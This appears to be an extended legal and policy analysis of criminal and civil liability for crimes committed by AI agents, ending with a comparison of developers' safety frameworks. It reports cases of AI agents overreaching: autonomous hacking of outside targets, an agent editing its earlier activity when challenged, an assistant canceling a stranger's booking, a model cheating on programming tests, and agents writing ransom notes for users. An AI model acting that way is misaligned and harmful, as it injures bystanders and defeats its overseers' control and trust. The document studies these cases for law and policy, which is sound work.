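In *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010), Gabriel Hallevy proposed going further and described three ways to assign criminal liability. The first treats the AI as an innocent agent of the person who used it, much as existing law would. The second extends the natural and probable consequences rule, so that a user who sets out to commit one crime is also guilty of a further crime his AI commits if he should have foreseen it. The third makes the AI itself a defendant.

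Extending the consequences rule would close much of the gap left by the loss of conspiracy and complicity. The leader who ordered extortion could be guilty of a foreseeable threat even though he had not intended it. But he would then be convicted of an intentional crime based on what he should have foreseen, which is a negligence standard. This is a familiar objection to the rule between humans, and it still applies when an agent replaces the subordinate.

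Hallevy argued that an AI could be a defendant because it can satisfy both elements of a crime. It acts, and he considered its ability to take in facts and pursue a goal enough for knowledge and intention. For punishment, he equated deletion with the death penalty and a period out of use with prison.

Sparrow objects to punishing machines because they cannot suffer, and this objection counts against deletion as a penalty. With today's agents, it is also unclear what a court would delete. The run that wrote a ransom note ends when its work is done, but the model behind it serves many other people and may exist in many copies. Shutting down the model would mainly hurt its developer and honest users, and an extortionist could switch to another model, as Aur0ra's operators did.

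In *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch seriously considered punishing AI but ultimately rejected the idea. They examined harms that would be crimes if a human had caused them but for which no human is criminally at fault. In one real case, a program in a 2014 Swiss art project bought random goods on an illegal online market and received ecstasy pills. The police seized the purchases, but prosecutors did not charge the artists.

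Abbott and Sarch answered the objection that an AI has no guilty mind by comparing AI to companies. A company has no mind either, yet courts convict companies by attributing their employees' states of mind to them, and some minor crimes require no guilty mind. They thought that convicting an AI could express society's condemnation of a harm and give developers and owners a reason to prevent it. But they concluded that punishing AI would require radical legal changes and might have serious drawbacks. They preferred modest changes to the criminal laws that apply to people, together with wider civil liability. One possibility was to designate a person to be responsible for a system.

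The Law Commission lists arguments for and against giving AI systems legal personality. Legal personality could fill liability gaps, but it could also become a "liability shield" for developers, and an AI system would need its own money for suing it to be useful. A criminal user might also try to avoid liability by claiming that the agent was the real offender. But convicting the agent need not excuse the user, just as convicting a subordinate does not excuse the gang leader.

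For the user who wants $10,000 by any means, a change in the law aimed at people would be more useful than a trial of his agent. A legislature could make it a crime to set an agent to work while aware of a serious risk that it will break into computers, if taking that risk is unreasonable. Prosecutors could then convict the indifferent thief without proving that he intended a particular kind of crime. The law could also cover people like Andrew, who asked his agent for another favor after seeing it exploit a flaw. Smith's concern about turning everyday use of agents into a federal crime also applies here, so much would depend on which risks courts found unreasonable.

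## What developers owe the victims of a user's agent

A shop that loses its customers' card numbers to a thief's agent could sue the thief, and would probably win if it could find him. But many attackers in the known cases are anonymous or abroad, while the model's developer has a public address and usually far more money. A negligence claim against the developer also does not require proof that anyone at the company intended a crime.

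Suppose a thief tells an agent to get card data from online shops, and the agent, which runs on the developer's servers, picks one shop and breaks in. The shop's owner spends $40,000 on investigators, letters to customers and a new checkout page, and then sues the developer.

### The steps of a negligence claim

According to *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025), the victim must show that the defendant owed a duty, did not take reasonable care, and thereby caused harm for which the law gives compensation. The two sides need not have dealt with each other before.

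The two sides will dispute whether the developer owed the shop's owner a duty of care. California makes everyone responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care, which sounds broad enough to include the shop, but American courts usually impose no duty to protect a stranger from someone else's crime unless the defendant's own conduct helped create the danger. The developer will therefore say that, at worst, it failed to stop a thief. The owner will say that the developer's computers ran the model that chose the shop and broke in. The owner's description fits a hosted agent better than it fits a gun, which the maker no longer controls once somebody buys it, but it fits poorly if the thief downloaded the model and ran it at home.

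To prove a breach of the duty, the owner has to name something the developer should have done. Judge Learned Hand expressed the usual test as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose a check for related requests across accounts would prevent 100 break-ins a year that cost their victims $40,000 each, or $4 million in total. A developer that could have run the check for $1 million was careless not to, while one that would have had to spend $10 million was not. The burden includes the cost of false alarms to honest users, which can be high, as the experiment by Brown and colleagues suggests.

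The owner must then show that reasonable care would have prevented the loss. The developer may answer that the thief would have switched to another model. Thompson rejected this kind of excuse as a matter of ethics, but it may work better in court, because a precaution that only sends the thief to a competing model doesn't prevent the loss. Much of the evidence is in the developer's logs, which the owner can normally demand only once the lawsuit is under way.

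Many courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, meaning those without injury or property damage, so the owner's bills may not be enough to support a claim. A person shot by an attacker has a stronger claim on this point than a company whose files an attacker copied.

### A crime between the developer and the harm

Even if better safeguards would have saved the shop, the developer can point out that a thief decided to rob it. Lawyers use the term "superseding cause" for a later event that relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability, and a deliberate crime by somebody else is a standard example. But under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, the crime does not relieve a careless defendant if the likelihood of such a crime was one of the things that made the conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who leaves a customer's front door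 open can't escape liability by blaming the burglar.

Courts look closely at what the defendant knew. In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), a landlord had cut back on security even though tenants kept being assaulted and robbed in the hallways. A federal appeals court held the landlord liable for a later attack on a tenant. In the British case *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), teenagers set fire to an empty cinema, and the fire damaged the buildings next door. The owner was not liable, largely because nobody had told it about earlier trespassing and small fires.

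*Operational Agency* (2026) separates what the user does from what the agent does. Under its proposal, when an agent has a high-risk design, its acts do not break the chain of causation between the developer and the harm, because they are the risk the developer created. A user's malicious prompt can break the chain, though the developer's earlier carelessness may still support some liability.

The separation is harder to maintain when the prompt is short. If the thief had named the shop and the flaw, the developer could say that a human planned the robbery and the agent only carried it out. In the example, the thief wrote one sentence, and the agent chose the victim and the method. The thief contributed only a criminal aim, though a court could well find that enough to break the chain of causation.

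### What published reports make foreseeable

By late 2026, a developer can hardly claim to be surprised by criminal use of agents. Anthropic described the false story about security testing in two reports in 2025, and the users of Cairn and the operators of Aur0ra told much the same story in 2026. These reports put every developer on notice, including those that publish nothing about their own users. This is slightly unfair to Anthropic, since a company that investigates and reports misuse creates evidence of what it knew. But the same reports show that Anthropic closed the accounts it found, which is evidence of care.

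*Acting with AI* (2026) argues that foreseeability is harder to establish than this suggests. A developer can't predict which false statement a model will produce, and a user can't predict what steps an agent will take to carry out a vague instruction. If neither can foresee the mechanism, the paper says, the test becomes a fiction that courts apply afterwards. This argument seems to demand too much foresight. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers left an open manhole with paraffin lamps around it, and a boy knocked one in and was burned in an explosion nobody could have predicted. The House of Lords still held their employer liable, because burns of some kind were foreseeable. By the same reasoning, the developer would only have to foresee break-ins in general, not this particular shop or flaw.

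The incidents in which no user wanted harm matter here too. Kajunju's argument that only the first company could claim ignorance of the danger applies to civil claims as well. Proving that a company should have expected a similar incident "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen", Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*

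The Hugging Face attack may not have been new. Voss (2026), in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a software developer's account of the legal debate, points to a paper on ExploitGym that OpenAI researchers co-wrote and that appeared in May, two months before the attack. In the paper's tests, GPT-5.5 captured 210 flags, but 90 of them did not count because the model had used a weakness other than the assigned one. OpenAI's usual filters stopped all attempts at exploitation when they were switched on, but OpenAI ran the July test with reduced safeguards. Voss expects anyone who alleges negligence to start with the reduced safeguards, but also gives the best reply, that removing the brakes for a crash test is no crime. That reply is weaker against a negligence claim, because a court would also ask whether OpenAI had taken enough care to contain the test.

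A developer can foresee a danger without knowing how to prevent it. A victim who can prove only that everyone knew criminals use agents has proved little about the developer's responsibility, just as common knowledge that criminals use cars proves little about a carmaker's.

### Other routes to the developer

The shop owner could try other kinds of claim, which differ in what the owner has to prove and in how much the thief's intention matters.

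| Route | What the victim has to show | Whether it matters that the user wanted the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer left out a reasonable precaution | Yes, unless the crime was one of the dangers the precaution should have dealt with |
| Product liability | The agent had a defect, such as an unsafe design | Yes, because the developer can say that the agent worked and a criminal misused it |
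| Negligent entrustment | The developer gave a dangerous thing to somebody it had reason to distrust | Yes, in the victim's favor, if the developer had signs of it |
| Employer's liability | The agent committed a wrong while working for the developer | Yes, because the agent was working for the user |
| Strict liability | The activity was abnormally dangerous and caused the harm | Less, though courts disagree about deliberate crimes |

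Product liability focuses on the product a company sold rather than on the company's conduct. In many American states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have avoided the harm. The victim might argue that a safer agent would have refused, and point to a competitor's agent that does. The developer might reply that an agent that obeys a thief is no more defective than a crowbar used in a burglary. The law is also unsettled on whether an AI model is a product. Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) reports that in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss, on free-speech grounds, product liability and other claims against the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI. The ruling came early in the case and did not settle any question about agents.

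Someone who lends a car to a drunk driver can be sued for negligent entrustment. The claim depends on what the lender knew about that particular borrower, so it works well against a developer that had flagged a user's account but left it open. It is nearly useless against a developer whose user opened an account an hour ago and lied about his job.

*Agents of Chaos* (2026) mentions another basis for a claim, unjust enrichment, which requires a defendant to hand over profits it made unfairly at others' expense. The developer would owe very little here, because the tokens for the whole NorForge campaign probably cost only a few thousand dollars.

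### Why an agent is not an employee

An employer has to pay for the wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it was careful. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, contrasted employees with agents in civil law much as Ohm did in criminal law. He said OpenAI would have been liable if an employee had broken into Hugging Face. According to Voss, Weil illustrated the limits of this rule with a nightclub, which is liable for a bouncer who handles guests too roughly but not for one who leaves the door to beat up a romantic rival. OpenAI's agents resemble the rough bouncer because they were working toward the goal the company had set, but the rule does not apply to them because they are not employees.

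If it did apply, it would help the shop's owner much less than it would help Hugging Face, because the thief's agent was working for the thief. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) sets out the American rules on agency, under which the person an agent works for (the principal) is liable for wrongs within the authority he gave, for wrongs he later approved, and for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising the agent. Applied to AI, these rules fit a criminal user almost perfectly, but the owner still can't find him. Only the rule on careless training seems to fit the developer, which trains the agent but is not its principal.

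There is also a technical obstacle. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the research institute LawAI, points out that an employer is liable only if the employee committed a wrong. An AI agent with no legal duties can't commit one, so there is no liability to pass on to anyone else.

### The argument over strict liability

Weil would prefer to make developers pay for certain harms however careful they were. The law already imposes this strict liability for blasting with explosives, crop dusting and keeping wild animals, because these remain dangerous even when people take care. He thinks developing the most advanced AI belongs on that list, with compulsory insurance from the moment a company begins to use a model internally. Keith Porcaro, a law professor at Duke University, makes a similar case in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*. LawAI's *Insuring emerging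 risks* (2024) would limit strict liability to a subset of AI harms and ease the rules for technologies that prove safer, as self-driving cars might.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) reports Calo's view that courts are unlikely to hold companies liable under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would have to prove negligence while the norms of reasonable practice are still emerging. Calo still thinks negligence claims can push companies toward better testing, as they have in computer security.

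In the earlier example with 100 break-ins a year, a developer without the check pays $4 million a year in damages under strict liability. It would install a check that costs $1 million but not one that costs $10 million, the same decision it would make under negligence. But in the $10 million case, the developer compensates the victims, who would get nothing under negligence. Supporters can add that a court judges only the precautions that somebody proposes at trial. A developer that pays for all the damage has a reason to look for precautions that nobody has invented yet.

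Critics can answer that the developer also has a reason to offer less. If it can't tell thieves from honest security testers, it may stop serving both, and a thief can move to a model whose developer no court can reach. Many people also find it unfair to hold a careful company liable for a crime that somebody else planned. This objection is much weaker in the Hugging Face case, where nobody outside OpenAI set the goal.

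Older cases on dangerous activities differ on whether strict liability covers harm caused by criminals. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978), thieves blew up a store of explosives to hide their theft, and Alaska's highest court held the companies that stored the explosives strictly liable. In *Rickards v Lothian* (1913), an unknown person deliberately blocked a washbasin and left the tap running, and the building's occupier did not have to pay for the flood. Strict liability would therefore not automatically help the owner of the shop. A legislature that wanted it to cover delegated crimes would have to state that explicitly.

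### What California's AB 316 leaves open

Since January 1, 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, enacted through AB 316, has barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a lawsuit by asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". In its analysis of the bill, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won with this defense. The closest example it cited was Air Canada, which told a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay about $812.

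The law changes little else. The victim must still prove duty, carelessness, causation and damage. Two business groups had objected that a defendant might be unable to present any evidence about how the AI behaved, but the final text expressly allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

California's AB 316 bars developers and users from arguing in their defense that an AI agent acted on its own. When a user orders a crime, the developer does not need that defense, because the law still lets it argue that the user gave the order. AB 316 is more useful to victims when the user intended no harm. If the member whose reservation Andrew's agent canceled had sued in California, neither Andrew nor Anthropic could have used the barred defense, though both could have argued that they had been careful.

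Evidence about the thief's fault can affect how much the developer pays. Suppose a jury finds the thief 90 percent at fault and the developer 10 percent. In some states, the owner could collect only $4,000 of the $40,000 from the developer. California divides damages this way only for harms such as pain and suffering, so the owner could generally collect the full financial loss from the developer, which would be left to pursue the thief.

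### The EU directive and the proposals in Congress

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It expressly treats software and AI systems as products, a classification disputed in the United States. A victim has to prove a defect, damage and the link between them, but not carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

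Under the directive, if a defect and a third party's act together cause the damage, that act does not reduce what the company owes the victim. This is better for victims than anything in AB 316, but it only helps once they have shown a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, considering how others will foreseeably use it. The preamble mentions foreseeable misuse, but its examples are a distracted machine operator and a child rather than a professional criminal who deceives an agent.

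The owner of the shop would probably lose for simpler reasons. Only individuals can claim, not companies, and the directive compensates injuries, damage to private property and the destruction or corruption of private data, but not purely financial loss. A patient who developed a recognized psychiatric illness after an agent threatened to publish her records might have a claim, but the clinic that paid the ransom would not. The directive also exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a business, which may include Cairn. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make claims for carelessness easier, but announced its withdrawal in 2025.

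Two 2025 bills in the US Congress take opposing approaches to developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill by Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let victims sue in federal court. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits if they publish details of their models. That protection would apply only when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use the models in their work, so it would not cover lawsuits by the victims of a thief who used one.

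A proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation could have created a broader exemption. Kevin Frazier, of the University of Texas, supported the ban because he feared conflicting state rules and thought it too early to rely on existing tort law. Weil opposed it in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025). The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban from a budget bill. In August 2026, Axios still described the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images, as the main federal law specific to AI.

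### Refusing illegal acts as a standard of care

If negligence remains the main route to liability, someone has to define what a careful developer does. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, suggests that developers, deployers and users should agree on best practices, which could later become the basis for a legal standard. It also says that at least one human or company should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes. *Acting with AI* proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard based on the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people plan. Good planning is not enough on its own, however, because an agent can plan well while helping its user steal.

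O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues proposed a more direct standard in *Law-Following AI* (2025). They want developers to build agents that refuse to break certain laws, even when the user orders it. To judge whether a developer took enough care, a court could ask whether a reasonable developer would have trained the agent to refuse what it did. Giving agents legal duties of their own would also remove the obstacle to employer's liability, because an agent could then violate those duties. LawAI prefers real duties to having courts pretend that the agent is a person, since the pretence might lead them to overlook how much agents and people differ.

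The standard gives clear answers only when the agent has enough evidence to recognize the crime. The instance of Claude that wrote ransom notes for GTG-2002 had that evidence, so its failure to refuse would count against the developer. An instance that tested one password for GTG-1002, in what appeared to be an authorized exercise, would have had little reason to refuse. When users split a crime into such small tasks, the developer's duty would have to include monitoring.

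Another objection is that honest security testers need to take the same steps as burglars. Laws also differ between countries, and where governments criminalize journalism or dissent, agents would have to refuse to help journalists and dissidents. Limiting the duty to acts that nearly every country punishes, such as extortion, would answer most of these objections. A thief could still switch to a model that someone has retrained to obey, so the standard would be more reliable at shielding developers from blame than at preventing thefts from shops.

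In the experiment by Ozer and colleagues, two Claude models never cheated on a programming test and GPT-5.6 Sol always did. If developers say they cannot make models refuse reliably, this result is some evidence against them. Cheating on a programming test is very different from burglary, but a lawyer could use such a gap between competing models to argue that a safer design was available.

### Lawsuits over harm that a user intended

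Several lawsuits test whether a developer owes anything to a user's victims, though they concern chatbots that allegedly gave advice rather than agents that acted. The family of Tiru Chabba, who died in a shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, sued OpenAI in May 2026. The family alleges that ChatGPT helped the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, plan the attack and told him when the campus would be busiest (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). Ikner has pleaded not guilty. The claims include gross negligence, product liability and failure to warn. *OpenAI facing lawsuits following Florida State dining hall shooting* (CampusIDNews) also lists negligent entrustment.

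OpenAI disputes almost every step of the plaintiffs' case. It argued in a motion that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn anybody (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In October it added that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too, as Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported on November 25 in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*.

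The families of victims in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, have better evidence of foreseeability. OpenAI had banned the shooter's account over conversations about gun violence eight months before the February 2026 attack. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that the company decided not to alert the authorities, although some of its safety staff urged it to. The shooter also had a second account, whose contents are not public. If the shooter got help with the attack through that account, the families could argue that banning the first account without a working check for new ones was no precaution. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted 30 new suits over this shooting in September.

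In November, James Gates, who survived an alleged poisoning, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He claims that ChatGPT fed his estranged wife's delusions about him and wrote what the complaint calls a "personalized plan" for his murder, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. In another case, a man killed his mother and then himself, and a federal judge ruled in April that a suit on behalf of his estate could continue alongside a separate one on behalf of hers. The ruling was procedural and did not decide whether OpenAI owed either of them a duty.

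If a hacked company sued, OpenAI's argument about factual information and any free speech defense would be much weaker, because the agent would have sent commands to the company's server. Section 230, the federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, would also be hard to apply. The Chabba family argues that it does not cover text that ChatGPT writes itself, according to Law Commentary's *OpenAI Sued Over Alleged Role of ChatGPT*. But the company would be suing over money, and courts are less willing to find a duty to prevent financial losses than deaths like those in the families' lawsuits.

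## How developers' safety frameworks separate misuse from autonomy

A court deciding whether a developer took reasonable care can compare the company's actions with its promises. For the most dangerous models, developers make these promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie certain capabilities to required safeguards. The frameworks mostly treat harm by a hostile user and harm by the model itself as separate problems, so it is unclear which category covers a crime that a user delegates to a model.

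OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from April 2025, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) from April 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) from July 2026. Companies revise these documents often; Anthropic issued five editions between February and July 2026. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework but does not appear to have published a replacement by December.

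The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed.

### Malicious users and misaligned models

OpenAI tracks three capabilities: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Each has a High level and a more dangerous Critical level. When a model reaches either level, OpenAI considers separate safeguards for a malicious user and for a misaligned model. The other documents make similar distinctions.

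| Document | Harm by a malicious user | Harm by the model itself | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A user "who can leverage the model to cause the severe harm" | A misaligned model "which autonomously causes the harm" | Against users: refusals, monitoring, restricted access. Against the model: alignment, oversight, containment |
| Google DeepMind | "threat actors using critical capabilities of deployed or exfiltrated models" | A model that may end up "significantly undermining human control" | Against users: safety training, account moderation, identity checks. Against the model: limits on what it can reach, audits, alignment training |
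| Anthropic | People who use a model to make chemical or biological weapons | "sabotage leading to irreversibly and substantially higher odds" of a later global catastrophe | Against users: filters, access controls, protection against theft of the model. Against the model: internal restrictions, code review, monitoring |
| EU Code | Malicious actors who find large cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction easier with a model's help | Loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model | One list of examples for all risks, including refusals, staged access and defenses against a model that undermines other safeguards |

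Anthropic has no threshold for cyberattacks, although nearly all the known delegated crimes are cyberattacks. The Code also covers the manipulation of large numbers of people, and Google DeepMind has a provisional level for that risk.

All four documents blur the distinction somewhere. OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity covers a model that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets "given only a high level desired goal". This describes a delegated operation, regardless of who supplies the goal. OpenAI also describes a model that keeps itself running, gathers resources and commits crimes, "whether when explicitly instructed, or at its own initiative". That wording covers both an agent following a criminal's instructions and an agent that nobody told to break the law. But OpenAI lists this ability only as a research category, which means it studies the area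 but has not yet set High and Critical levels for it.

Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems includes systems that could commit sabotage if directed toward it "either deliberately or inadvertently", so it could cover harm that a person directed. Google DeepMind expects misuse and misalignment to become more dangerous together once models can greatly speed up AI research, and it sets its highest levels for that ability. The Code asks companies to consider a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities, and doesn't limit each safeguard to either human misuse or autonomous model behavior.

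### Three cases

The levels in these frameworks describe what a model can do. They don't classify crimes, but a crime can show that the model involved has reached a particular level. Each developer's framework covers only that developer's own models, so applying all of them to the same cases is a thought experiment.

The table uses GTG-2002's extortion campaign against at least 17 organizations, the NorForge campaign against more than 1,200 websites, and the AISI run in which an agent told to attack a simulated network tried to put malicious code into a real software project.

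| Document | Ransom set by an agent | Mass break-in from a short instruction | Attack outside the permitted targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Possibly High for the hacking; no level for setting the price | Probably High | Possibly High for the hacking; safeguards against misalignment follow only for large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind | Probably none | The cyber level, if such attacks would add up to severe harm | Probably the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness |
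| Anthropic | None | None | None, unless the same model could sabotage something far more important |
| EU Code | Probably too small | Possibly cyber offense | Possibly loss of control |

The ransom is small by the standards of these documents. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If 17 organizations had each paid $500,000, the total would have been $8.5 million. Taking "hundreds of billions" to mean at least $200 billion,

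$200 billion ÷ $8.5 million ≈ 23,500 campaigns.

Ransoms don't include the cost of repairs or lost business, but even if the true damage were ten times higher, it would take about 2,350 such campaigns to cause severe harm. But one of the dangers OpenAI associates with the High level is a greater number of ordinary cyberattacks, so a model can reach that level even if no single user comes close to causing severe harm with it.

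These levels barely cover the agent's most unusual contribution to GTG-2002, which was reading a victim's accounts and setting a ransom. That work requires financial judgment and the ability to write a threatening letter, and a cyber evaluation tests for neither. Google DeepMind's level for harmful manipulation comes closest, since a ransom note is meant to change someone's behavior when the stakes are high. But that level covers models that can systematically change people's beliefs and behavior, with severe harm as the likely result.

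The mass break-in fits OpenAI's High level much better. A model reaches that level if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of relevant weaknesses. The NorForge agents got into over 100 websites after short instructions from a user. It is unclear how well the websites were defended, but the condition about finding and using weaknesses does not depend on that. OpenAI would have to add safeguards against misuse before releasing such a model.

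Google DeepMind asks whether a model helps enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The published facts about the NorForge campaign aren't enough to apply this test, because nobody knows how much data the attackers took. Google DeepMind also has tracked levels for harm that is significant but less than severe. It has set them for weapons of mass destruction and misalignment, but not for cyberattacks. A model that might carry out a medium-sized cyberattack on its own could therefore reach the tracked level for misalignment, even though a comparable attack ordered by a thief can fall below every level.

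That tracked level, which Google DeepMind calls stealth and situational awareness, fits AISI's worst run fairly well. It covers a model that can work out relevant facts about its situation and get around basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out that it significantly undermines human control. AISI's agent researched the people who ran the software project and edited its own earlier activity when someone challenged it. The agent failed, but a model can reach this level without succeeding, because the company only has to be unable to rule out the harm. A model at this level needs regular risk assessments and, if the results are bad, further safeguards such as monitoring of its reasoning.

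OpenAI's rule fits the same run less well because, at the High cyber level, it requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", and AISI is an outside tester. The attack on Hugging Face came from inside OpenAI and involved about 1,200 agents, but the company could argue that a test doesn't count as deployment.

The Code alone does not settle any of the three cases. Companies that sign it must define their own risk levels and decide which to accept, so a case that counts as cyber offense at one company may fall below the lowest level at another.

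### What usage policies can and cannot catch

Anthropic limits its framework to the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence or to the stability of global systems. It leaves other concerns to research on AI's effects on society and to its usage policy, which sets rules for customers. OpenAI also says that its wider safety work addresses many harms less severe than those its own framework covers. The large developers' usage policies prohibit hacking and extortion, however small the victim's loss, and allow the company to close the account of anyone who breaks the rules.

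There is a case for dealing with smaller crimes this way. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it had sharpened its critical levels to identify the threats that need the strictest governance. If a single false refund claim could hold up a release as a biological weapon could, companies would have a strong reason to weaken the procedure. Companies can also learn from thousands of fraud cases, but they have to prepare for a biological attack without having seen one.

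Anthropic used this approach against GTG-2002 when it banned the user's accounts, but at least 17 organizations may already have been harmed by then. Account bans also do little against an agent like the one Symantec captured, and nothing against a model that a thief has downloaded.

A usage policy has a more basic limitation when an agent causes harm that nobody asked for, because closing the user's account does not change the model. AISI did not ask its agent to attack outsiders, and Andrew did not ask his assistant to cancel a stranger's gym class. Small-scale overreach therefore has nothing comparable to the rules and penalties that cover small-scale misuse.

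The nearest substitute is a document that describes how a model should behave. OpenAI updated its version, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company made faithfulness to human intent the foundation and listed harm minimization among four other values. It wants models to understand what people intend instead of just following their instructions literally. Such a model would probably have known that Andrew did not want anyone thrown out of a class. It would also understand a thief's intent better, so whether it helped him would depend on whether harm minimization takes priority. OpenAI said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new version.

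### Reasons to plan for them separately

Developers need different defenses against hostile users and misaligned models. They can check customers' identities, refuse their requests and close their accounts. None of this would have stopped the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because they had no customer and were working on a task OpenAI had set. Stricter containment on OpenAI's research computers would have been far more useful in that case, but it would not have protected GTG-2002's victims, who were attacked by a paying customer of Anthropic.

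OpenAI also suggests different tests for the two risks. To test its defenses against misuse, it proposes letting testers try to trick the model, rewarding people who find ways past its refusals, and counting how many accounts a tester can open without detection. For misalignment, testers can act as the agent and see whether the monitoring catches them. They can also deliberately weaken a barrier and see whether the model gets past it. If it can't, the company has some reason to trust the full-strength version.

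Google DeepMind requires safeguards against misuse only for external releases, because outsiders normally can't use a model it hasn't released. A misaligned model can do damage before release, so the safeguards against misalignment also apply to high-risk uses inside the company.

When Google DeepMind judges the risk of misuse, it considers what other public models can do and how well their developers protect them, because a thief whom one company refuses may find a similar model elsewhere. It doesn't list this factor for misalignment, for good reason. Weak safeguards on a rival's model may mean that one more model adds little to what thieves can already do, but they don't make Google DeepMind's own model less likely to attack somebody unprompted.

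These are good reasons for a company to have separate teams and tests, but weaker reasons for assuming that every dangerous event has only one kind of cause.

### Where the separation breaks down

The same capability can make an agent useful to criminals and dangerous when it acts on its own. An agent that can break into a hospital's network might do so because an extortionist ordered it to, or on its own initiative while looking for a missing statistic. The commands and the damage could be identical in both cases. OpenAI recognizes this overlap in cybersecurity, where its High capability level requires safeguards against both misuse and harmful autonomous behavior.

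OpenAI is less consistent elsewhere. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online critique, points out that cyber is the only category in which a model's level triggers safeguards against misalignment. At the High level, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse for biology and chemistry, and only security controls for AI that improves AI. The gap is somewhat smaller than the critique suggests, because OpenAI lists a report on misalignment safeguards as a possible response for a High model in any category, though writing a report is a weaker requirement than having the safeguards.

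Another problem is that many safeguards against either the user or the agent rely on the other being trustworthy. OpenAI might argue that a model is safe because it understands and follows instructions, "even when vague", and those instructions rule out severe harm. This is reassuring if an honest person wrote the instructions, but the same ability would also help an extortionist who gives a vague order. Restricted access has the opposite weakness, because a bank may be a trustworthy customer even if its agent is not.

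| Safeguard | Thief with an obedient agent | Honest user with an agent that overreaches |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Helps if the agent recognizes the crime | Hardly helps, because the request is harmless |
| Checking who the user is | Helps unless the thief lies or steals access | Does not help |
| Training the agent to follow instructions closely | Makes the agent more useful to the thief | Helps |
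| Asking the user to approve risky steps | Does not help, because the thief says yes | Helps if the user reads the request |
| Limiting what the agent can reach | Helps if the developer sets the limits | Helps |
| Training the agent not to harm outsiders | Helps | Helps |
| Monitoring by the developer | Helps | Helps |

The safeguards that help against both misuse and harmful autonomous behavior do not depend on the user's good intentions, so a developer with limited money has some reason to start with them. However, users can still defeat an agent's training by splitting up a task, and limits on what agents can access make the agents less useful to honest security testers.

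OpenAI recognizes part of this, writing that refusals and usage monitoring can also restrain a misaligned model, and that an adversary may take over a model and cause harm with it. One misalignment test it suggests combines hostile requests with specially built environments, which is close to the case of the cautious thief who wants to rob one shop and whose agent attacks thousands. However, the test is meant to find the limits of the model's values, not to determine what happens to bystanders when both the user and the agent are dangerous.

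Separate assessments can also hide the total risk. Suppose a company accepts up to a 3 percent chance of severe harm from each source, and estimates 2 percent for misuse and 2 percent for misalignment. It would approve the model on both counts. If the two risks are independent, though, the chance of at least one severe harm is

1 − 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 4 percent.

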